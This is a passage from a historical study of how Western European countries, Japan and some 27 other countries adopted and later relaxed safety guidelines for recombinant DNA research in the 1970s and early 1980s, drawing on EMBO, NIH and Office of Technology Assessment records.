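American and European molecular biologists already formed one community. Most of them worked in the United States, but Fredrickson notes that the NIH also funded European laboratories, including those of François Jacob and Jacques Monod at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. Paul Berg described his planned SV40 hybrids at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, where about eighty people discussed the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering until midnight. In September 1972, some fifty biologists from twelve countries spent an evening discussing the same subject near Basel, nine months before the Gordon Conference that alarmed the Americans. Members of EMBO, the association of elected European scientists, heard the Berg letter's recommendations at meetings in Belgium and New York weeks before *Science* and *Nature* printed it.

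EMBO was a private body, but governments paid for its work. In 1969 twelve Western European countries signed a treaty creating the European Molecular Biology Conference, which financed EMBO's fellowships, courses and workshops and left EMBO to run them. The safety rules spread across Europe without a treaty on gene splicing, but the 1969 treaty gave the scientists who promoted them an organisation, a budget and regular access to officials.

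In July 1975 EMBO's delegates to Asilomar reported to the governments of the Conference. They proposed that European scientists use the Asilomar and Ashby reports as interim guidelines, and that EMBO set up a standing advisory committee on recombinant DNA. Representatives of West Germany, France, Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Ireland said their countries had or were considering national committees. Italy, Austria, Denmark and Norway had no such plans yet. Britain supported the EMBO committee on condition that it concerned itself "only with the operational and technical aspects of the subject" and left regulation and legislation to each government. The Conference agreed unanimously.

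The committee formally came into being in January 1976. All its members were scientists, among them Sydney Brenner, the Swiss molecular biologist Charles Weissmann, the gut-infection specialist Ephraim Anderson and John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary. Its job was to advise governments, research councils and individual researchers who asked, organise training, and collect different countries' rules. Its advice was not binding, but several members also sat on their own countries' committees, so they could help draft a European recommendation and then argue for it at home.

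The first formal request from a national committee came from the Netherlands in April 1976 and concerned an experiment by Richard Flavell of the University of Amsterdam. Tooze warned his colleagues that their own committee's credibility, at least among the Dutch, would depend heavily on their answer.

### The American rules as a maximum

Tooze and Brenner attended the La Jolla meeting in December 1975, where the RAC settled its draft of the NIH Guidelines. Within two weeks Tooze sent the other members a summary and called for an urgent meeting. He wrote that many of the smaller countries were expecting advice on whether the American guidelines would suit Europe.

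The committee met at a Heathrow Airport hotel on 14 and 15 February 1976 and proposed that Western European countries other than Britain, which was preparing its own scheme, adopt the coming NIH Guidelines. The members reasoned that estimates of the risks rested more on conjecture than on evidence, so a second set of guesses would be no better than the first. They found the American text internally consistent, though weak on how to put the rules into practice. According to a passage in the draft minutes that the final version omits, Hans Georg Zachau of the University of Munich did not believe that European countries could arrive at substantially different rules and argued that recommending the American ones was the only possible course.

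The committee called the American rules "the upper limit of stringency necessary", whereas a safety standard usually sets a minimum that a cautious country may exceed. If the NIH required a P3 laboratory for an experiment, a European government that demanded P4 would exceed what the committee thought justified. The members also planned their own experiments to measure the hazards, partly hoping to relax the rules.

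They had a professional reason for wanting the same rules as the Americans. If laboratories in Zurich and California try to clone the same gene, and only the Swiss one has to find a P4 facility, the Californians will probably publish first. Weissmann had complained in July 1974 that a "fairly small group of colleagues" had in effect banned experiments of great scientific interest, while Europe had no facilities for doing them safely. Tooze thought in 1976 that Europe had largely "missed the boat" but could still catch up. He told an interviewer that if Stanford was the Mecca of the field, EMBO had to make sure that somewhere in Europe was "at least Jerusalem".

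In a later recollection on EMBO's website, Tooze acknowledges that "many of the people involved wanted to do recombinant DNA experiments". The governments had asked for technical advice, and the people best able to give it stood to lose if the advice was strict. American critics objected to the RAC for the same reason.

### The complaint about a European veto

The committee also tried to influence the American guidelines. On 18 February 1976, eight days after the NIH's public hearing ended, Weissmann sent the minutes to DeWitt Stetten, the NIH's deputy director for science and chairman of the RAC. He wrote that EMBO would regard "any further tightening" as "unwarranted by the limited evidence that is at hand".

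The letter arrived at a useful time, because some speakers at the hearing had asked for stricter rules and Donald Fredrickson had not yet decided. If he tightened the draft and the Europeans refused to follow, American scientists would work under heavier restrictions than their competitors. In April the science journalist Nicholas Wade described EMBO's influence over the draft as a kind of "veto power". Speakers at the Cambridge city hearings that summer quoted his article at length to denounce foreign influence on the Guidelines.

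Cassata and de Chadarevian conclude that EMBO influenced the final drafting by using international competition as leverage. This influence fell short of a veto, because the NIH still tightened the draft in several places, for instance by banning the release of engineered organisms. Cassata and de Chadarevian also name no stricter proposal that the NIH dropped because of Weissmann's letter. The Europeans may have strengthened the position of Americans who already opposed further restrictions, but this effect would be hard to detect in the finished text.

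### Two codes and two European bodies

The British code of August 1976 set stricter laboratory requirements and called for case-by-case review, which disrupted the plan for a single set of rules. Governments then asked EMBO which code to use.

The EMBO committee compared the two codes at its second meeting, in September, and left each country to choose between them. Russell lists the conditions it attached. Every country should have a national committee that reviewed proposals, set the containment for each and had the right to inspect laboratories. Nobody should carry out the experiments that the NIH prohibited. The minimum level of physical containment should be the British Category I, because the members considered P1 and P2 less strict. This was a change from February, when they had treated the American rules as a maximum.

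They also advised against combining procedures from the two codes. A country that adopted the simpler American laboratory requirements and the looser British rules on bacteria could end up with less protection than either code provided on its own.

The European Science Foundation (ESF), an association of national research councils and academies founded in 1974, had its own committee on the subject, under Povl Riis of the University of Copenhagen. It included lawyers as well as scientists. It too warned against mixing the codes, but it recommended the British one, and the ESF's assembly agreed in October 1976. According to Russell, the ESF committee preferred the British code for these reasons:

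- It covered every laboratory, whoever paid for the work.
- It relied more on physical containment, which laboratories had used for longer than weakened bacteria.
- It was more flexible, because a national body set the precautions for each experiment.
- Other European countries were likely to have laws similar to the British safety legislation behind it.

The two organisations were also competing for the leading role. In the autumn of 1976 Arthur Rörsch, the secretary general of the intergovernmental Conference, proposed making EMBO's committee the highest advisory body on recombinant DNA in Western Europe. The British delegation opposed him. It valued the committee as a "repository of scientific and technological wisdom" but wanted the ESF to handle policy, and the Conference put off the decision. In January 1977 the ESF set up a Liaison Committee for Recombinant DNA Research, which first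 met in March.

The Liaison Committee brought together national advisory committees, EMBO and the European medical research councils. Representatives of the NIH and the Canadian Medical Research Council also attended, so European officials heard about American changes directly. Research councils ran most of the national committees, which gave the ESF a more direct route into policy than EMBO had as an association of individual scientists. EMBO's committee became the Liaison Committee's technical adviser, and Tooze belonged to both. Neither committee had authority over governments.

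### What the countries did

The table combines Russell's account of the national schemes with a July 1979 survey in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a report for the US Congress. The second column gives each country's position when EMBO reported on Asilomar.

| Country | National committee in July 1975 | Rules at first | Rules by 1979–80 | Laboratories |
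|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Existing or under consideration | Asilomar, then American | Its own, using both codes | 12 |
| West Germany | Existing or under consideration | Asilomar, then American | Its own, using both codes | 10–20 |
| Netherlands | Existing or under consideration | Disputed | American | 7 |
| Sweden | Existing or under consideration | British planned, with the American prohibitions | American | 2 |
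| Switzerland | Existing or under consideration | American | American | 18 |
| Denmark | None planned | British | British | Several |
| Norway | None planned | American | American | Number not given |
| Italy | None planned | Its own | Its own | Number not given |
| Austria | None planned | None | None | 0 |

Belgium, with six laboratories, combined the two codes despite warnings against mixing them. Finland, with three, mainly followed the American rules. Denmark was the only country in continental Western Europe that still modelled its rules on the British code alone, so the ESF's 1976 recommendation had little lasting effect on the choice of containment levels.

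**France** began organising controls before the American or British rules existed. In June 1974, before the Berg letter appeared, the molecular biologist Philippe Kourilsky applied for a grant that included gene splicing. The state research agency later gave him the money but asked him not to use it for gene splicing. He and about ten colleagues then asked the government to set up a system of control. The major research institutions signed an agreement to submit all their experiments to a central committee. The agreement in effect covered industry too, so the government saw no need for a law.

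From June 1975, France had two review bodies. A Control Commission of fourteen experts, with four observers from trade unions and technical staff, met monthly to review proposals and considered about fifty in its first two years. An Ethical Review Group was meant to examine the philosophical, legal and moral questions that other countries' committees mostly left out, but it dealt only with the few cases that the Control Commission passed on. France published its own code in December 1977.

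People at the Pasteur Institute disagreed about whether to do the work. In an unofficial vote in the molecular biology department, some 30 per cent opposed building a special laboratory for it. A wider poll that included technicians and junior scientists found 80 per cent against, though worries about the institute's finances complicated the dispute. The committee that ran the department went ahead. The scientists on national and European committees were mostly senior, and the wider poll suggests that they did not represent the views of everyone who would work near the bacteria.

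**West Germany** gave the task to a commission of its main research funding association, with members from industry and trade unions. The commission used the Asilomar recommendations and then the American rules while it worked on a national code. It had produced four drafts by March 1977 and adopted the code in February 1978. Officials also drafted legislation, but scientists opposed it, and dividing responsibility between the federal government and the states proved complicated. The country still had no law at the end of 1980.

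**The Netherlands** came closest to rejecting the common approach. In March 1977 its national commission recommended the British code with some American elements, in line with ESF policy. Trade unions and left-wing parties lobbied against the recommendations, and the government ignored the commission's advice and asked scientists for "the greatest possible restraint". As a result, Dutch researchers did nearly all their recombinant DNA work with material that others had prepared elsewhere, or went to foreign laboratories. After a change of government, experiments at the two lowest containment levels became easier to do. The main research funder then enforced the American rules as a condition of its grants, but as late as 1981 the Dutch rules were, in Russell's judgement, probably the toughest in the world.

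**Sweden** set up a committee of eleven that resembled GMAG, with members drawn from parliament, industry and trade unions. Workplace safety and environmental laws required scientists to submit their proposals for approval. The committee first planned to use the British code and add the American list of prohibited experiments. By 1980 it had switched to the revised American containment levels, which were then less strict than the British ones, but it kept its British-style administration.

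In **Switzerland**, a commission of the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences, at first made up only of experts, recommended the American rules and a voluntary register of researchers. Swiss cell and molecular biologists overwhelmingly accepted the rules at their annual conference in April 1977. Some speakers wanted the rules to be legally binding and the public to take part in decisions. But the twenty-five cantons were responsible for public health, which would have made a national law difficult.

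### Expertise, convenience and competition

Shared expertise made it easy for Europeans to accept the American rules. The members of EMBO's committee had helped shape the debate at Asilomar, two of them had watched the RAC write its draft, and Zachau doubted that Europeans would produce anything very different. But expertise cannot explain why most of the continent chose the American code over the British one, because British scientists knew the same biology and came up with a different scheme. The EMBO committee itself thought the risk estimates were largely conjecture, and the evidence available in 1976 did not favour either code clearly enough to settle the choice.

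Convenience is a good explanation for why countries borrowed a code. Norway had no committee planned in mid-1975, and five years later Sweden had only two laboratories doing this research. Such countries had little reason to spend years writing their own code, the way West Germany did. From August 1976 they could have borrowed either the American or the British code, but the American one was probably easier to use because it did not need a central group to judge every proposal. This advantage mattered less in France, West Germany and Sweden, which set up central review anyway.

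Competition with American laboratories best explains which code countries chose and what later happened to it. In February 1980 the EMBO committee urged European countries to quickly remove any differences that arose when the NIH changed its rules, because stricter rules would put their molecular biologists "at a disadvantage". It treated any difference from the American rules as a problem in itself, whatever the hazard of the experiment. The committee backed countries that relaxed their rules to match the American ones, advised against GMAG's new method of scoring risks, and opposed special legislation in West Germany and Denmark.

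This explanation has two limits. New evidence about the safety of K-12 appeared in the same years, so a country that followed the Americans in relaxing its rules might have done so because of that evidence. The Dutch government, under pressure from Dutch unions and political parties, kept its strict rules for years even though Dutch scientists were taking their experiments abroad. Scientists' fear of falling behind could produce common rules only where politicians left the decision largely to scientists.

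### The high-containment building at Heidelberg

Following another country's rules also meant following any changes to them, which was expensive for anyone who had built facilities to comply. In June 1974, a dozen scientists from Western Europe and Israel asked EMBO to consider providing a special laboratory for risky experiments, possibly at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, a joint research centre of EMBO's member countries then under construction in Heidelberg. John Kendrew, the centre's first director-general, was reluctant because he would have to ask governments for more money and had planned the centre mainly for research on the structure of biological molecules.

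Asilomar strengthened the case for a special laboratory. The EMBO delegation called for one "meeting the most stringent specifications" in its report on the conference, which the Bodleian Libraries quote in their catalogue of Kendrew's papers. Britain instead offered existing high-containment rooms at Porton Down. The other delegations preferred Heidelberg, and most disliked the idea of starting a gene-splicing programme inside a British defence establishment.

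In July 1975 Kendrew proposed a separate hut of about 400 square metres for 1.7 million marks, or about $690,000. By November the plan had grown to 700 square metres, including 200 for the medium- and high-risk laboratories. Building and furnishing it would now cost about 5 million marks ($2 million), and running it 2.3 million marks ($1 million) a year. The centre's council approved the plan after its finance committee found that governments would not have to pay extra.

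Builders finished the hut in November 1977. The centre then had to hire and train a safety officer, test the facilities and get the West German safety commission's agreement. P3 work began at the start of 1979, just as the first relaxed version of the NIH Guidelines took effect. The West Germans lowered their requirements too, and many member states built P3 laboratories of their own. By November 1980 nobody had asked to use the Heidelberg building for a P4 experiment.

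The money was not all wasted, because Kendrew had also planned the building for the centre's own gene-splicing research and for training visitors. Four research groups in the field soon joined his staff, and in his June 1981 report he described the building as "probably the most crowded part of the Laboratory". The council decided to keep some P4 capacity for countries that had none.

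## Japan and the spread to some 27 countries

Competition with American laboratories explains much about Western Europe's rules but less about Japan's. Japanese companies had long experience with fermentation, the industrial growing of microbes, and stood to gain from gene splicing. Yet Japan issued its first guidelines in 1979, the year the NIH's first relaxed version took effect, and kept them stricter than its main competitors' for several years.

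### Two nearly identical sets of guidelines

The Ministry of Education, the Science and Technology Agency, and the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, developed the Japanese policy. Nagai, Nukaga and colleagues (2009), in *Self-regulation of recombinant DNA technology in Japan in the 1970s*, found that groups of molecular biologists and geneticists played a key role alongside the officials. They also describe the Asilomar conference as a significant influence.

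Japan had two sets of guidelines because two authorities shared responsibility for recombinant DNA research. The Ministry of Education issued rules for academic research, on the recommendation of its own advisory Science Council (a different body from the Science Council of Japan). The Science and Technology Agency issued rules for everyone else, including industry. The Commission of the European Communities' 1987 translation, *Guidelines for recombinant DNA experiments*, dates the agency's set to 27 August 1979. *An International Approach to Biotechnology Safety*, a study for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, calls the two sets "virtually identical".

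Both followed the NIH in combining physical containment with weakened bacteria and matching the two to the estimated risk. They also left much of the supervision to each institution. A laboratory's supervisor sent every plan, and every change of plan, to the head of the institute. The head asked a safety committee whether the plan met the guidelines and what training the staff needed, then decided whether to approve it. A safety officer monitored the work and reported to the committee.

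Experiments also needed the government's approval if they used a host or vector it had not approved, DNA from certain organisms, or genes for toxins lethal to vertebrates. So did certain large-scale work and any deliberate release into the environment. Most of this list resembles the NIH's list of prohibited experiments.

### The scale of relatedness to humans

Like the NIH, Japan set precautions mainly by how closely the source of the DNA was related to humans. It then considered what else was known about the source, whether the researcher had purified the DNA, how many clones the experiment would produce and how much culture the laboratory would grow. Purity and the number of clones matter because a shotgun experiment produces many unidentified clones, any of which might carry a harmful gene.

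This kind of scale was awkward for drug companies. The proteins they most wanted to make, such as insulin and interferon (a protein that helps cells resist viruses), come from human genes, which sit at the strict end of the scale whatever the protein does. Britain had by then adopted Brenner's method, which estimated the chance of actual harm. According to *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*, a 1984 chapter comparing six countries' biotechnology rules for the US Congress, Britain allowed insulin and interferon to be made at a lower containment level than the United States did.

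### Why the Japanese rules were among the strictest

The limit on volume mattered most to industry, because a company that wants to sell a protein has to grow its bacteria in large tanks. In Japan, anyone who wanted to grow more than 20 litres needed the government's permission, and only six companies had obtained it by about 1983. The threshold was twice the NIH's ten litres, but permission was difficult to get. In the United States, a company following the guidelines needed only a review by its institutional biosafety committee, and in Switzerland it could move to larger volumes without special approval.

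Japan also severely limited which organisms researchers could use as hosts and vectors. *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation* described these limits as probably the containment measures with the greatest impact in any of the six countries, and warned that they might stop commercially promising research altogether.

Timing may account for part of Japan's strictness. In January 1980, five months after the Science and Technology Agency issued its guidelines, the NIH moved most experiments with *E. coli* K-12 to its lowest containment levels. Any country that had based its rules on an earlier American text would then have looked strict by comparison, without adding any restrictions. But timing does not explain why Japan required government permission for work above 20 litres. If Japanese officials had cared only about keeping up with American industry, they probably would not have kept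 that requirement while companies were trying to bring their first products to market.

### How the government enforced guidelines without a law

The Ministry of Education could enforce its guidelines through research grants, much as the NIH did. *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation* states that the Japanese rules technically applied only to government-funded research, although UNIDO describes the agency's guidelines as covering industry too. In either case, six companies had sought and obtained permission for large cultures.

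According to *International Aspects* (Macer, 2000), a survey of Japanese biotechnology policy, guidelines could be so influential in Japan partly because the ministries that issue them also grant the licences and permissions that companies need. Ministries often govern through this kind of "administrative guidance", which is not law. A drug company that ignored the guidelines would have risked annoying officials whose approval it needed for its products. The British and American schemes had no close equivalent in the 1970s.

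### From relaxation to a statute

In 1983, the Council for Science and Technology, which advised the prime minister and oversaw private research, was expected to recommend the main change for industry, an end to the general requirement for permission for work above 20 litres. Large-scale plants would fall into two classes. LS1 plants would follow rules like those of an ordinary microbiology laboratory, while LS2 plants would handle more hazardous microbes under stricter rules. By 1986, according to UNIDO, only "certain large-scale work" still needed the government's approval.

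While this rule loosened, the government began to control experiments with plants and animals, approving guidelines for them in February 1984. Researchers had to isolate engineered plants, keep their pollen and seeds from spreading, and ask the government before sending the plants to another institution. The guidelines barred them from breeding engineered animals or putting recombinant DNA into human or primate eggs.

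In 1986 Japan's ministries for industry, health and agriculture added their own guidelines, following recommendations from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The industry ministry's guidelines covered industrial uses of recombinant DNA, and the health ministry's covered drug manufacturing. The Science and Technology Agency amended its research guidelines in September 1987. The Ministry of Education's white paper *Explaining Life Phenomena* (1994) refers to a version for universities issued in 1991.

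Researchers and companies still complained that the rules held them back. By 1994 Japan had run 13 field trials of genetically modified organisms, compared with more than 1,000 in the United States. Macer attributes some of the delay in Japanese biotechnology to strict or bureaucratic regulation, though other factors may also have limited the number of trials.

Japan's environment agency tried to introduce a law on genetic engineering in 1992, but academics and the five ministries and agencies that already had guidelines blocked it. Japan passed a statute only in 2003, to carry out a treaty on living modified organisms. The statute replaced the research guidelines in February 2004, according to ICRweb, a Japanese training site for medical researchers. Japan had by then relied on guidelines for nearly 25 years. An ordinance of January 2004, which Kyoto University lists among the relevant rules,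 sets the containment measures for research.

### Where the figure of 27 countries comes from

The figure of some 27 countries rests on one survey. The Committee on Genetic Experimentation, a body of the International Council of Scientific Unions, sent questionnaires to national respondents and reported the situation as of July 1979. The Office of Technology Assessment printed the results in 1981, listing 28 countries with guidelines, including the United States. A UNIDO paper written for a meeting in January 1986 repeated the list without Italy and gave the total as "approximately 27". The later figure is not an independent check, because the paper's author, Geoffrey Karny, reused the old survey, which he believed was still essentially current. He had been the legal analyst on the 1981 report.

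The table sorts the 28 countries by the model they reported.

| Model | Countries |
|---|---|
| Wrote their own | Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan, Soviet Union, United States, West Germany |
| American, wholly or mainly | Brazil, Finland, Hungary, Mexico, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland |
| British | Denmark |
| American and British | Australia, Belgium, Taiwan, East Germany (also Dutch) |
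| American and Soviet | Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia (also West German) |
| European Science Foundation | Yugoslavia |
| Not stated | Israel, New Zealand |

Nineteen countries reported modifying guidelines written elsewhere. Sixteen of them used the American rules, alone or with others, and five used the British. Yugoslavia may also have used the British code indirectly, through the European Science Foundation, which had recommended it.

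The countries that "wrote their own" rules were less independent than the phrase suggests. France and West Germany had worked from the American and British codes. UNIDO lists only Canada, France, West Germany and the Soviet Union, not Japan, as exceptions to the general borrowing. Even the Soviet rules' ten-litre limit on cultures was probably borrowed, because there is no scientific reason to choose ten litres rather than eight or fifteen. It need not have come from the NIH, since the Asilomar statement used the same figure and five Soviet participants had been at the conference. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and France had a ten-litre limit too. Japan's limit was 20 litres, which suggests that its officials adapted what they borrowed.

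### What the count shows

Five years after the Berg letter, governments and academies on both sides of the Cold War had adopted similar precautions without a treaty. Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia combined Soviet rules with American ones. Nearly all the countries that answered the question about deliberate release of engineered organisms restricted it, though Britain replied that the issue had not yet arisen.

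The count of countries doesn't measure how much research the rules governed, because it gives every country equal weight. Japan reported 35 laboratories, more than any country except the United States and Britain. Hungary reported one or two, and Israel reported one. If a country with a single laboratory adopted the American text, its government may have had to do little more than translate it.

How binding the guidelines were varied by country. Sixteen countries could enforce theirs through research funding. Hungary and the Soviet Union reported guidelines with the force of law, while Finland's were voluntary, although it planned to write them into its law on infectious diseases. The committees that ran the schemes also varied in membership. Canada's had five lay members and six scientists, Norway's included a lawyer and an artist, and Yugoslavia's consisted of three geneticists.

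Above all, the respondents were describing rules, which are only indirect evidence of what people did in the laboratory. The survey lists Japan among the countries with a nationally directed monitoring system, but in answer to another question Japan named the principal investigator and the safety officer as the people who monitored containment. Principal investigators were therefore partly responsible for checking their own experiments. *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation* cautions that foreign governments generally had more discretion over enforcement than the American government, so the conditions in which companies worked might have differed widely from the written rules.

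The Soviet Union is the most serious example. On paper, it had one of the strictest systems in the survey, with legally enforceable rules, local biosafety commissions and state inspectors. But a questionnaire about laboratory safety could not have revealed the secret weapons work with recombinant DNA that later reports describe.

### Whether research moved to places without rules

The survey named eleven countries that had no guidelines or had not sent up-to-date information: Austria, Ghana, India, Iran, Jamaica, Korea, Nigeria, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Sudan and Turkey. None of them reported a laboratory doing recombinant DNA work, and neither did the Philippines. All 26 countries that did report laboratories had guidelines, including Yugoslavia, whose laboratories were still in preparation. On this evidence, work had not moved to countries without guidelines by 1979.

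The evidence is thin, however. Eleven of the twelve countries that reported no laboratories had said so in earlier questionnaires, so some of the information was already old. China and Spain do not appear in the survey. A company that had moved an experiment abroad to avoid its own country's rules would also have had little reason to tell a committee of scientists.

Still, there are good reasons to think that few people tried. In the 1970s gene splicing required trained molecular biologists, purified enzymes, bacterial strains and plasmids, and these were concentrated in countries that already had rules. A country usually had no reason to write guidelines until somebody there wanted to do the work. Laboratories and guidelines may therefore have appeared in the same countries only because rules followed the research. This pattern does not show that researchers would have avoided an unregulated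 country with good laboratories.

Movement between countries with stricter and looser rules is more plausible, and there is a documented case of Dutch scientists taking their experiments abroad. For industry, the rules differed most on large cultures, which needed permission that was hard to get in Japan but no special approval in Switzerland. Switzerland had 18 laboratories in 1979, a large number for a small country, but its large drug industry would have wanted them anyway. To find out whether looser rules attracted any of this work, a historian would need records of projects that one country refused or delayed and another then accepted. The 1979 survey did not cover such projects.

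## Why the rules were relaxed

By the time the 1979 survey counted 28 countries with guidelines, the NIH had already begun to relax the rules that most of them had borrowed. It lowered its containment levels in January 1979 and twice more in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted most gene splicing from the Guidelines. NIH officials said the changes reflected what scientists had learned. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* gives this official account, in which experts agreed in 1977 that K-12 was harmless and later experiments supported further changes. Susan Wright puts more weight on industry and international competition, and Cassata and de Chadarevian found that European scientists pressed the NIH hard to loosen its rules. New evidence explains fairly well why the NIH relaxed the rules for ordinary experiments in K-12, but it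 explains much less of the change for experiments with viral DNA, because the NIH acted there before the main tests were published.

### What researchers learned about K-12

Roy Curtiss, who had promised to stop his own experiments after the Berg letter, was one of the first to change his mind. His laboratory had since built χ1776, the weakened EK2 bacterium. In 1977 he wrote to Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, about his experiments with *E. coli* to assess the risk. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, he concluded that the K-12 strain and its usual vectors posed no danger to humans. Curtiss (1977) also wrote a letter that June about how legislation before Congress defined recombinant DNA, and he called for lighter containment for K-12.

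His opinion carried weight because he had been cautious at first and knew the K-12 strain well. But he used K-12 in his own research, and results with one laboratory strain could not show what a plasmid would do after moving into hardier gut bacteria.

The NIH was paying other laboratories to test the same barriers. A naval laboratory simulated accidental spills, the University of Michigan tested how long the bacteria survived in mice, Tufts University used mice and human volunteers, and researchers at the University of Texas studied survival in sewage treatment plants. Spending on this work peaked in 1978 at just over $500,000.

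In June 1977 the NIH brought 45 specialists in infectious disease and microbiology to Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review old and new findings. They reached three conclusions:

- K-12 does not flourish in the human gut.
- Nobody had shown that the kind of plasmid the Guidelines permitted could spread from K-12 to other *E. coli* there.
- K-12 did not become harmful even when researchers used standard genetic methods to give it genes known to help other bacteria cause disease.

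The last finding addressed the fear that a stray piece of DNA might turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. If genes chosen for their role in causing disease could not do this, a random fragment was very unlikely to. According to UNIDO, specialists explained that a bacterium needs more than one or two new genes to cause disease, and that such a change usually makes it less able to survive.

The second conclusion was weaker, since a failure to observe plasmid spread does not rule it out. The RAC had accepted in 1976 that a plasmid could move to other bacteria if K-12 first picked up another plasmid to carry it. The Falmouth meeting also left the question of viral DNA's risks largely open. The worry was that K-12 might deliver a virus to a person's cells, which it could do without becoming a pathogen itself.

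Some of the reassurance came from gene splicing itself, which researchers used to discover that the genes of animals and plants contain introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the instructions for making a protein. Bacteria cannot normally remove introns, so a bacterium that took up a random human fragment would probably not make a working human protein. This made shotgun experiments, which put random DNA fragments into bacteria, look much safer. It gave no reassurance about experiments in which researchers deliberately gave bacteria a gene they could use.

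In April 1980, a workshop in Pasadena calculated a worst case for *E. coli* K-12 engineered to make insulin. It assumed that the bacteria escaped, that someone swallowed them, and that they replaced all the *E. coli* in that person's gut. It also assumed that they devoted 30 per cent of their protein production to the insulin precursor, and that the body absorbed every molecule, although the gut absorbs proteins very poorly. The bacteria would then add 0.6 units of insulin to the 25 to 30 units a person makes each day, or about 2 per cent. Similar calculations for several other hormones gave changes below 10 per cent. The result for interferon was less reassuring, because the bacteria might release about 70 micrograms, then the maximum daily dose in cancer treatment, and nobody knew what long exposure to that amount would do.

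### Draft findings in Congress

Scientists used the new evidence politically before most of it was published. In 1977 Congress was considering bills to regulate the research, and the Office of Technology Assessment describes a concerted campaign by scientists against the stricter provisions. They circulated reports that supported their case as soon as they could get them, including some drafts.

A then-unpublished report that bacteria and higher organisms exchange DNA in nature helped change opinion that year. Its experiments could not show how often such exchanges happened, or that the products were harmless. The Falmouth papers, *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. coli K12*, appeared in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* in May 1978, after the bills had stalled.

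This practice put opponents at a disadvantage, because without a published paper they could not easily examine the methods behind a conclusion. It also let the side with an interest in lighter rules choose which drafts legislators saw. Later work mostly supported what the scientists said about K-12. But the evidence and the lobbying were not entirely separate causes, because the same people often produced the findings and used them to argue against legislation.

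### The French experiment and the December hearing

The 1976 Guidelines in effect required a P4 laboratory for copying the DNA of an animal virus in *E. coli*, since no EK3 system existed. European scientists thought this excessive. In November 1977 the EMBO advisory committee called for much lighter containment in general, especially for work with the K-12 strain. It said the American levels for viral DNA in particular were too strict and asked for an international group of virologists to review them.

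By December, France's main research body had drafted rules with containment levels very close to those EMBO wanted. The French Control Commission and the EMBO committee both approved an experiment by Lennart Philipson, a Swedish virologist, and Pierre Tiollais of the Pasteur Institute. They planned to put fragments of DNA from adenovirus, a common cause of colds, into a bacterial system developed at the institute. They would work in a P3 laboratory, whereas the United States required P4 for the same experiment.

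The NIH had the French draft when it held a public hearing on its own revision in mid-December. John Tooze of EMBO presented the committee's view that the American rules were too strict. He proposed that Europeans and Americans review the levels for animal viruses together. *The New York Times* reported that a British scientist at the meeting had described European studies in progress that the American rules still barred.

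A regulator can read a report like that both as a warning that its own scientists are falling behind and as evidence that a P3 laboratory is safe enough, since experts in another country have looked at the experiment and judged it so. Such evidence would be a good reason to reconsider a rule, but in this case the European judgement was not very independent. Philipson belonged to the EMBO committee that approved his experiment, and the French draft followed the same committee's recommendation.

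The Guidelines put Americans at a competitive disadvantage in some cases, though the Office of Technology Assessment found little information about this. Two European groups got a head start of about a year on hepatitis B virus while the Guidelines prohibited Americans from cloning its DNA. Some American drug companies lost time because they had to build better containment facilities first.

### Ascot and the polyoma tests

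The NIH took up Tooze's proposal quickly. Virologists from the United States and six European countries met at Ascot, near London, at the end of January 1978, less than seven weeks after the hearing. Tooze organised the workshop with Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, two NIH scientists who were working on their own tests of the risk. Britain's GMAG received no official invitation.

After three days the participants concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in bacteria was no more dangerous than working with the virus itself or its DNA, and in most cases less dangerous. They recommended much lighter containment for most viruses. The comparison was sensible. Laboratories already grew whole adenovirus outside P4 facilities, so it was odd to require P4 for fragments of it. Critics replied that a bacterium might carry a virus to people or tissues it would not normally reach. Nobody had evidence that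 viruses readily escaped from bacteria and infected people, but as of January 1978 nobody had published a direct test either.

Rowe and Martin tested whether bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus could cause tumours in animals. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumours in rodents, because it was close to a worst case. A few molecules of its DNA can cause tumours when injected directly into an animal, and it was the most infective tumour virus known for hamsters. They joined the DNA to a plasmid, put the plasmid into *E. coli* and exposed animals to the bacteria. No tumours appeared. They reasoned that if polyoma was harmless inside *E. coli*, less infective tumour viruses probably would be too.

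The bacterium had kept the viral DNA from reaching the animals' cells, but splicing had not made that DNA harmless. Some combinations of plasmid and viral DNA caused infections when the researchers gave them to animals without the bacteria. Some people suggested that polyoma might be unusual, and at one RAC meeting a speaker proposed repeating the test with several other viruses. But testing more viruses would not have satisfied everyone, because the next one could always be the exception.

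EMBO ran a separate test. Its committee originally planned to introduce bacteria carrying polyoma DNA into mice, but the experiment published in 1979 used mouse cells growing in dishes. Researchers joined polyoma DNA to plasmid or phage DNA and applied it to the cells. None of the spliced molecules was as infective as polyoma DNA alone, and most were far less so. The work took two years, partly because GMAG had to approve the protocol, and involved the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London and a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down.

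Cells in a dish have no gut, immune system or resident bacteria, so this experiment could not show what would happen in a person. But it showed that splicing reduced the DNA's power to infect, which is useful evidence about one step in a possible infection. Tooze and Charles Weissmann, who had both campaigned for lighter American rules, co-wrote the paper. That is a reason to check the work carefully, which other laboratories can at least do with a published experiment but not with a workshop's verdict.

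### The American revisions, 1979 to 1982

The first revised Guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. The table lists this revision and the four that followed. The entries for the later four follow Johnson's chronology.

| In force | Main changes | What had come shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| January 1979 | Lower containment for most experiments; some exempt; a procedure for further changes | Falmouth; the French draft; Ascot |
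| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many K-12 experiments; most researchers using K-12 notify only their local committee | Publication of the polyoma tests |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for other hosts; NIH stops reviewing experiments that already have a set level | The hormone calculations; a Supreme Court ruling that inventors can patent engineered organisms |
| July 1981 | Research with K-12 and a few other hosts exempt | A letter from representatives of local biosafety committees |
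| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still compulsory for institutions with NIH money | A proposal to make the rules voluntary |

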